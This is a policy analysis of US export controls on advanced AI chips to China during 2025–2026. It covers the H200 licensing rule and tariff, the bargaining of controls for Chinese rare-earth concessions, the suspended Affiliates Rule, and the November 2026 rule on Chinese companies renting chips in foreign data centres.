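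Some of the most ambitious conditions apply to buyers that rent out computing power, as Alibaba and Tencent do. The seller has to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and the other embargoed countries. It must also verify that the buyer will not, without BIS's agreement, transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from publishing an open model trained on licensed H200s. The buyer also has to keep military users from getting remote access to any such model. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it is hard to see how it could check this one, since most of the evidence would be in Chinese data centres.

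### The tariff and the law on charging for exports

Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips on 14 January, the day before the H200 rule took effect. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff applies to chips not intended for use in the United States. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that imports for American data centres are exempt.

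The US government raises money from H200 sales to China through a 25% tariff on imports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the January rule covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial if Nvidia ships them to China directly from Taiwan. The chips therefore have to enter the US, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects the tariff, before they go to China. American importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but no refund is available here, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*. The duty on a chip with a declared value of $30,000 is $7,500.

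This roundabout route probably exists because the 15% charge of August 2025 was legally weak. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that clause to a federal harbour charge in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* It held that exporters did not have to pay because the charge rose with the value of the cargo, which made it a tax rather than a fee for a service. A share of revenue also rises with the value of sales. ECRA separately forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with an export licence application.

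The main defence of the payments is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to make them. This seems weak because the agency asking for the money could also refuse the licence, but the companies had little reason to sue over a deal that reopened the Chinese market to them. The arrangement also stayed informal. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

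The tariff is easier to defend legally because the Constitution allows duties on imports. Oddly, though, it is based on an investigation that found chip imports threaten national security, yet it taxes only the chips that later leave the country. A challenger could argue that it is effectively an export tax, and I don't think it's obvious whether that argument is right.

A more practical objection is that the tariff gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

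### What China bought in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures on 19 November 2026 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about a quarter (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026).

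An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so the approvals come to at least 880,000 H100 equivalents. By comparison, Biden's Diffusion Rule would have capped ordinary licensed sales to a country such as Poland at about 50,000 over three years.

The approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000), all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, the former official who worked on Biden's controls, called this "astonishing" in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The four companies' 272,000 chips are 31% of the total, which matches his figure of over 30%, although he was referring to chips shipped and the data cover only approvals. According to Inquisitr, the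 Pentagon added some buyers to its list after BIS had cleared their licences. The list is separate from BIS's definition of a military user, so these approvals didn't necessarily break the January rule.

Other reports give more reason to doubt the reviews. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Commerce Department cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, even though the company had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted investment firm. If that is right, the rule's detailed conditions on customers had little effect in at least one case.

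Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved, mainly because Beijing limited imports. By May the US had cleared about ten companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the first chips under Beijing's case-by-case import licences arrived in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

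AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by November, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October.

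These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. If that sum had paid for all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost only $4,000. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sales yet, or the estimate may be too high.

Kress also announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied Trump for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) attributes his departure partly to an affair with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to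 Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The halt was Nvidia's decision, and the government did not withdraw its policy. The Commerce Department defended its licensing by citing the January rule. Later that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US did not need further restrictions on older Nvidia chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

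### Is the H200 an old chip?

Trump said in December that the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The main strategic arguments are that the chips are no longer the best, and that selling them takes revenue from Huawei, keeps Chinese developers on American software, and funds American research.

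The first is true in the sense that Nvidia has newer chips. The table uses Nvidia's advertised specifications for its own chips and outside estimates for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most powerful AI chip when Trump made his decision.

| Chip | TPP (approximate) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Within the January 2026 performance limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3.2 | Not applicable |
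| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | No |

A B200 has more than twice the H200's TPP, so American companies keep a considerable lead per chip. But the H200 beats the Ascend on both measures. Lutnick's argument in July that the H20 was a weak chip doesn't apply to the H200. The H20 was slow at training, while the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, the chip the 2022 rule was meant to keep out of China.

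In the Bureau of Industry and Security press release on the rule, Kessler argued that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022. It makes sense if the US mainly needs to stay ahead, but less sense if the total amount of computing power matters, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Measured only by arithmetic speed, 880,000 H200s equal about 390,000 B200s.

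Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned in January that China would probably overtake the US in AI if Nvidia sold its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The expert witnesses at the same hearing did not think China was about to take the lead, but they also warned against giving it more advanced chips. The rule partly addresses Mast's concern by capping the volume of sales, but the cap is high, at half of American purchases. For BIS to approve all 3.4 million chips that companies requested, American customers would have had to receive 6.8 million of the same models.

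### Would the sales hurt Huawei?

The argument about Huawei is that Chinese companies will buy H200s instead of Ascends, which leaves Huawei less money to improve its chips. This is true only if H200 sales leave Huawei with chips it can't sell. In June 2025 Kessler himself told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If Chinese companies want far more chips than Huawei can supply, Huawei will sell everything it makes either way, and the H200s will add to China's total.

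The argument gets stronger as Huawei's production grows, since Nvidia and Huawei would then compete for the same orders. But if Nvidia chips were cheap and plentiful in China, Huawei might have more chips left to sell abroad, which is what opponents of the Diffusion Rule feared.

Beijing has also shown that it can protect Huawei's market whatever Washington does. It held back H200 imports while Chinese companies were short of computing power, evidently because it cared more about reducing China's dependence on the US than about easing the shortage. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said before the rule took effect that China was "rejecting" the H200. If so, the sales could do little to hurt Huawei or to help China's AI developers.

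### Software and research

The software argument is based on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, which run on Nvidia's own chips. A company that has written its code for CUDA has to rewrite and retest parts of it before switching to Huawei's chips. Huang made a broader version of the argument in April 2026, saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

Switching away from CUDA is difficult, but Chinese developers already have large numbers of Nvidia chips and can rent more abroad, so they would not abandon it as soon as sales stopped. New sales would matter more over several years. This dependence also gives the US leverage only if it can cut China off, and the more often it threatens to do so, the more reason Chinese companies have to switch.

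Just Security's *Trump’s Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* makes this point about the H20, which the US allowed, then banned, then allowed again for a fee within a few months. Customers who saw this have good reason to build a relationship with Huawei, even if its chips are worse. The article argues that the US should concentrate on chipmaking equipment, which is much harder to smuggle than chips, and that banning chips designed to comply with the rules may be counterproductive. By that reasoning, steadily selling the H20 might have done more to keep Chinese developers on CUDA than suddenly offering the H200.

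Just Security also argues that revenue from China pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. This is true of many chip companies, but it is a weak argument for Nvidia at present. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development, roughly a tenth of its revenue, and about $34 billion on buying back its own shares, so a shortage of money was not limiting its research. The Wire China reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024 because sales elsewhere grew faster than sales to China. The argument could become stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

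Nvidia has also disputed the security concern, telling The Wire China that commercial chip sales were no more of a threat than sales of airliners or pickup trucks. The comparison works for most of what Nvidia sells, such as gaming cards. It is less convincing for data-centre chips, because the same H200 can run a shopping assistant or help plan military operations, and the seller has no way to tell which it is doing.

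On the evidence so far, the policy has produced few of its promised benefits. Beijing's import limits also prevented most of the harm critics expected, so 2026 is a poor test of what would happen if China bought everything BIS approved. The critics still have the better case on Huawei and research. The software argument is more plausible, but American policy would have to be more predictable, and the Chinese government would have to be willing to let its companies remain dependent.

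### What keeps Blackwell out of China?

Trump excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, from the December announcement. Under the January rule, BIS still presumes it will deny license applications for any chip above the performance limits, and the B200, a Blackwell chip, is far above them. Some critics therefore slightly overstate their case when they object that the exclusion was only Trump's decision and that no rule prevents him from changing it.

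But the same presumption applied to the H200 until January, and BIS removed it without asking for comments first. In August 2025, Trump had already suggested that he might allow the sale of a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. When a reporter asked about Huang's hopes of selling a reduced B300, Trump replied, "I think he's coming to see me again about that." CSIS's conversion of the Diffusion Rule's cap implies a TPP of about 60,000 for the full chip, so even a version with half the performance would have scored about 30,000, nearly twice as much as the H200.

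Mast's AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in such sales. Sacks opposed it. According to ArcaMax, he endorsed a post complaining that the bill would limit Trump's ability to use chip controls to position the US against China.

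## Should export controls be open to negotiation with Beijing?

Trump's officials let companies sell the H20 and the H200 to China in return for money. They have also traded other controls for concessions from Beijing, which Biden's officials had said the US should never do. Sullivan told The Wire China in 2025 that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, pointed out that China has long claimed the US uses export controls for economic leverage, and that the US has consistently denied it. The denial matters diplomatically because Washington cited security when it asked Japan and the Netherlands to give up sales.

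Trump bargained over a control in his first term, when he lifted the ban on ZTE while negotiating with China over trade. During his second term, a former official who had worked for both him and Biden described "a transactional environment" in which the administration would do little on export controls until Trump had most of what he wanted on trade. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, rejected the premise of Biden's position. He called the idea that the controls aim to keep AI from the Chinese military "a nice lie" and said the real aim was economic competition. If he is right, there is much less reason to keep the controls out of economic bargaining.

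### The curb on chip-design software

In April 2025, days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. Exports of rare earths and magnets to the US slowed sharply. In late May the Commerce Department retaliated by restricting exports of chip design software to China.

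It did this by letter, as it had with the H20. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), Cadence now needed a licence to supply its design software if any party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Synopsys and Siemens received similar letters. According to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025), the three companies have more than 70% of the Chinese market, so Chinese chip designers had few good alternatives.

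The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on 2 July, after Beijing agreed to resume some rare-earth sales. It had applied to Cadence for 40 days. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that the company was already restoring its customers' access.

Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought the curb looked like a negotiating tactic because keeping it would have been disproportionately disruptive. The Wire China reports that BIS staff were not involved in drafting it, which supports that view. As a tactic, it worked reasonably well. The US got some rare earths back by lifting a restriction that had not existed two months earlier, although China kept its April licensing system.

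The software restriction is hard to defend as a security control. If Chinese access to the software was dangerous in May, it was still dangerous in July. If it wasn't, the US had shown Chinese designers that they could lose their tools over an unrelated dispute, which gave them a good reason to try a Chinese supplier. Trivium also asked whether Biden's chip controls might be next, and five months later Trump announced the H200 sales.

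### How the Affiliates Rule works

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 is a harder case because people who wanted tighter controls had been asking for something like it for years. The law firm Kelley Drye calls it "long-awaited" in *Decoding BIS's New 50 Percent Rule*.

Until then, BIS had applied Entity List restrictions to a listed company and any part of it that was not "legally distinct", such as a branch office, but not to separately registered subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm to do its buying. BIS would then have to find that firm, get the other agencies to agree and publish another rule. The Treasury had long avoided this problem in its financial sanctions, which automatically extend to any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties.

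BIS copied the Treasury's test. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2025) works through an example with two listed companies, A and B, that each own part of an unlisted company, C:

A's 35% + B's 15% = 50% of C

C is therefore restricted, although neither A nor B controls it. If BIS presumes denial for A but reviews applications for B case by case, it presumes denial for C too. C owns 50% of another company, D, so D is also restricted. BIS does not multiply the stakes along the chain, which would give A and B together only 25% of D (50% × 50%) and leave D unrestricted.

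The test has an obvious gap, because the rule does not restrict a customer that is 49% owned by one listed company if no other listed company has a stake. BIS made a significant minority stake a red flag and asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold.

The rule is stricter than the end-use controls on sellers' ignorance, because a seller is liable even if it did not know who owned the buyer. If it knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer but not how much, it must find out or get a licence, unless an exception applies. This puts the burden on the party that wants the sale. It also makes compliance difficult for honest exporters, because many Chinese companies are privately held and their ownership is hard to trace.

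*Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) cites an estimate that the rule extending the Entity List added controls on 20,000 companies in China alone. BIS expected the rule to lead to only about 170 more licence applications a year, presumably because most exporters would drop a restricted customer rather than apply for a licence they were unlikely to get.

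### China's response and the truce

On 9 October, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced its broadest mineral controls so far. They covered five more rare earths, some processing technology, lithium-battery technology and industrial diamonds. China also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the US does over foreign chips made with American tools.

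Koren and Spicher describe this as retaliation for the Affiliates Rule. They are probably right about the timing, but ten days is a short time to write such complicated rules, so Beijing may well have had them ready and been waiting for an occasion.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the US agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China suspending the October controls. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect. Freshfields, another law firm, points out that the suspension applies to listed companies' affiliates everywhere. The US therefore also stopped applying the rule to subsidiaries of listed Russian and Iranian companies, and got nothing from those countries in return.

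A year later, both governments extended the truce by two months. BIS did not mention China in its notice or give a security reason for the delay. It said it would consider the public comments on the original rule in future rulemaking.

China's commerce ministry announced its matching extension on 9 November 2026, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. It also kept two older measures on hold. One bars exports of dual-use goods to certain American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The other bars a group of American companies from trading with or investing in China, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). On 24 November the ministry extended a fourth suspension, this one of a mineral export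 ban imposed during the Biden years.

| Measure | Imposed by | Date | Paused until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | US | September 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| Wider controls on rare earths, batteries and diamonds | China | October 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organisations | China | April 2025 | About 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on trade and investment by 11 US organisations | China | April 2025 | About 10 January 2027 |
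| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | China | December 2024 | 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | China | April 2025 | Not paused |

The last row matters most to American manufacturers. Global Rift's newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still need a separate licence for each shipment of the seven metals. China can therefore slow supplies without breaking the truce.

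### The companies BIS did not list

The truce has also affected decisions outside its terms. BIS added 143 organisations to the Entity List between March and October 2025, by Miller & Chevalier's (2026) count, about as many as Biden's BIS added in its December 2024 package. BIS then added none for more than a year. Koren and Spicher found that it had made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, a pace that would have meant about eleven rounds during that pause.

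In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved more than 100 companies for the Entity List, but the Commerce Department had not published their names (*DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, Malay Mail, 2026). At least 75 were Chinese organisations working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. They included DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, whose absence from the list had puzzled critics of Biden's last equipment rule. People familiar with the matter said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions.

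The delay probably matters less for DeepSeek than for obscure companies. Any American supplier of advanced chips already knows that DeepSeek is Chinese and that the countrywide rules apply. But some of the unpublished names belonged to companies that had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. One of Reuters' sources said that listing such companies is more important because American sellers may not know what they do. The list also needs constant upkeep. Koren and Spicher cite Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to update the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept changing its name.

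BIS finally made additions on 23 November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia smuggling investigation, and six others. All seven were in Singapore, Thailand or Malaysia, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS was evidently willing to act against companies it suspected of diverting chips, as long as they were outside China.

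It is easy to see why officials kept putting off the rest. After Busan, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in the first half of 2026 and at the White House in September, and they were due to meet again in Shenzhen in November. With a summit every few months, any listing of a Chinese company risks spoiling the next one. The Chinese government welcomes the delay. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called it "a positive signal" for relations.

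### Is a control worth trading?

The main argument for bargaining is that China has leverage. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, which American missile, car and chip factories need. A shortage of rare-earth magnets for missiles is a security problem too, so the US could reasonably give up some export controls to solve it. A deal could also give the US time to develop other suppliers.

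Supporters can add that a suspended rule is easy to restore. BIS has already written the Affiliates Rule and does not need Congress to approve it. The rule will come back into force automatically in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. In the meantime, the formal ownership test is the one Biden used for four years.

That is true of the text, but listed companies' subsidiaries will keep the goods they buy during the suspension. By 10 January the rule will have been suspended for fourteen months. Freshfields suggested that exporters use the pause to recheck their customers, but the customers can use it too, for example by selling shares until listed owners hold only 49%.

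Short extensions also discourage companies from preparing. If a supplier drops a profitable Chinese customer that the rule would restrict, and BIS then extends the suspension, the supplier has lost the business to a competitor for nothing. Suppliers will therefore probably wait until the last minute.

The objection about retaliation is more serious. Twice in 2025, China restricted rare earths and the US dropped a control to get them back. Beijing has good reason to conclude that such restrictions work. The US might have avoided some of this by offering only lower tariffs, which it was already negotiating.

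US allies also have reason to object when Washington bargains over its controls. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule restricted it too. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the Dutch authorities responded by freezing changes to Nexperia's assets and personnel. China then blocked exports of the chips that European carmakers bought from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and exempted civilian uses only after the US and China held talks. The Dutch government got into a dispute with Beijing partly over a rule that Washington suspended within weeks. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan adopted its own controls mainly to keep China from developing military AI. Tokyo will find it harder to defend those controls to Japanese toolmakers if the US trades its own for minerals.

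The software curb was useful mainly as something to trade, but the Affiliates Rule served a security purpose. BIS had consulted four other departments and concluded that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" US security, yet it returned to that standard six weeks later. Unless its finding was wrong, the US gave up real security in exchange for the truce, and the unpublished listings added to that loss.

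### Did refusing to bargain protect Biden?

Biden's officials did not offer to trade away their controls, and China retaliated anyway. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium, used in radar and some chips, and germanium, used in infrared sights. In December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US.

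Refusing to bargain doesn't prevent retaliation, but it does mean that China gains nothing by retaliating, since Biden withdrew no control in response. But the ban on the three metals was still in place when he left office. China suspended it only in November 2025, after the Busan deal, and it can take effect again in late January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Trump's bargaining won temporary relief from a ban that Biden's policy had accepted.

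China's measures became much broader in 2025, when it began restricting rare earths and claimed control over goods made abroad. It first required licences for rare-earth exports after Trump imposed tariffs, but before he had traded away any chip control in his second term. His willingness to trade controls may therefore not be to blame, and China might have imposed the requirement even under a president who refused to discuss export controls.

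The truce has not stopped retaliation either. In June 2026 the Pentagon added more companies to its list of alleged Chinese military companies. China responded by barring exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). Two of them, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build an American rare-earth supply, which would reduce China's leverage.

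Yet the Pentagon's list did not lead Beijing to abandon the truce, and Beijing seems to have tolerated more than Kessler feared. On 19 November 2026 BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and four days later it listed Megaspeed. The next day, China extended its pause on the gallium and germanium ban.

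## Should Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres have been restricted earlier?

The rule BIS published on 19 November 2026 deals with a gap that had existed since Biden's first chip controls. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia, because US rules governed where a chip went and who received it.

### Why renting was legal

BIS settled the legal question long before anyone trained large AI models. It advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. That was reasonable at the time, because the government wanted to protect the machine and its software, and a foreign engineer who ran a simulation on a rented server got only the answer. From October 2022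 the government wanted to withhold the computing power itself.

BIS dealt with part of the problem in 2023, when it began to require a licence for buyers headquartered in China, wherever they operated. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. Alibaba therefore needed a licence to put H100s in its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them all to Alibaba.

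Analysts noticed this at once. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 rules as "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service", and CNAS (2023) listed access to cloud computing among the unresolved issues. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, was already known to have rented access to A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

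### What Biden proposed and what BIS said under Trump

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The idea came from an order Trump signed on his last full day in office in January 2021. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reported in December that Commerce might still update the proposal by the end of the year, but the department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

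The proposal would not have stopped any Chinese company from renting chips. It covered only American cloud companies and their foreign resellers, so a Singaporean firm that bought its own Nvidia servers would have had no duty to identify its customers. Its main benefit would have been to give the government a much better idea of who was renting what from American providers.

Biden's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued by BIS, went slightly further by adding a red flag for cloud providers that help a Chinese-headquartered company train a model covered by the control on weights. That control did not yet cover any existing model, so the red flag did not affect ordinary renting. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that month, Lennart Heim pointed out that AI chips can be used remotely, so a company the US wants to keep away from chips can use ones in Malaysia.

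When Trump's BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it issued guidance on training AI models. BIS warned that sellers might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for a Chinese company, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This implied that sellers did not need a licence if the customer was training a chatbot.

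BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about the headquarters test, because the rule had moved that test, for the most powerful chips, into the section that BIS would not enforce. Some companies wondered whether a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia could now buy chips outright. BIS took a year to clarify that it could not, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Even then, BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

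### How much Chinese companies relied on it

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Renting accounts for only part of that, so the estimate is best read as an upper limit on renting's share.

The individual deals are easier to pin down. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes an arrangement that gave ByteDance the use of about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, without breaking the rules then in force. At about 36,000 TPP per chip, that comes to

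36,000 × 36,000 ≈ 1.3 billion TPP

or about 82,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have capped ordinary licensed sales to the whole of Malaysia at 790 million TPP over three years. For another comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under Trump's licences by early November 2026. ByteDance's one Malaysian cluster would have about twice their total TPP, and it consists of Blackwell chips, which Trump has refused to let Nvidia sell to China.

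ByteDance was also in talks about 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose customers included Alibaba, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026.

Officials could have foreseen much of this. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reported that companies such as ByteDance had "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud providers. It counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024 to serve all its traffic. A year later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could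 not import chips.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS wrote the rule as an end-use control on the chips. As Morrison Foerster explains, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that meet the 2023 headquarters test. That test now applies to the data centre's customers as well as to the buyer of the chips. BIS did not declare that renting computing power is an export, although some summaries say so, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old position without abandoning it.

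The control applies worldwide, so it covers a data centre in Norway as well as one in Malaysia. It also covers a change of use. If a Thai operator buys chips for Thai customers and later rents them to Tencent, it needs a licence at that point, even if it wasn't a party to the original sale. A seller also can't rely on the *de minimis* exemption by putting the chips in a server made mostly from foreign parts.

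"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

or about 333 B200s. An operator cannot stay under the limit just by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up "linked data centres". These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

| Cluster | TPP (approximate) | Multiple of the threshold |
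|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
| The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 | 32 million | 2.7 |
| 7,000 B200s that ByteDance discussed in Indonesia | 250 million | 21 |
| 36,000 B200s for ByteDance in Malaysia | 1.3 billion | 108 |

Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that BIS exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media. This spares a lot of ordinary commerce, but the chips that choose videos for TikTok users can also train a language model. ByteDance, one of the largest known Chinese renters of chips abroad, makes much of its money from recommendations, so BIS will depend on someone checking how the company uses the chips it rents.

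Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that the main threat is to cut off their supply of new chips. That threat could be much weaker for a company that already has all the chips it wants than for one that plans to expand.

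The 90 days are also long enough for a major training run. If all of ByteDance's Malaysian chips were running and worked on one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each H100 equivalent, they could perform

82,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,800,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is more than twice the level at which Biden's rule would have begun to control a model's weights. An immediate cut-off would have prevented this, but would also have left operators with no time to find other tenants or apply for licences.

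### The five added countries

A control based on knowledge works badly if the buyer lies about its plans. BIS therefore added a simpler requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A seller now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of these countries, whatever the buyer says it will do. This gives officials a chance to ask who the tenants are before the chips arrive.

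The requirement exempts sales to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US, as long as the seller files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. There is a security reason for the difference, since the US can more easily investigate and punish an American company. But it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, which the governments of the five countries will probably notice. American companies still need a licence under the end-use control if they plan to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

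BIS also told other governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and listed import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations as possible responses. Singapore and Malaysia would have to take this seriously, but BIS has not said in detail how much evasion a country would have to tolerate before it responded.

The same document repealed the Diffusion Rule and tightened the checks on foundries. BIS (2026) announced that the document was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

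### Is 12 million TPP the right limit?

The limit looks high if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training good models. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a statement in the rule that it will undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models on US chips. A lab with 758 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months.

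A lab could also rent at several sites, for example by taking 750 H100s from each of 20 unrelated operators. It would then have 15,000 in total, with no operator over the limit. It could not easily train one large model this way, because sites connected closely enough for that would look like linked data centres. But it could run finished models, generate training data or test ideas on small models, and a modern lab needs a great deal of computing power for all of these.

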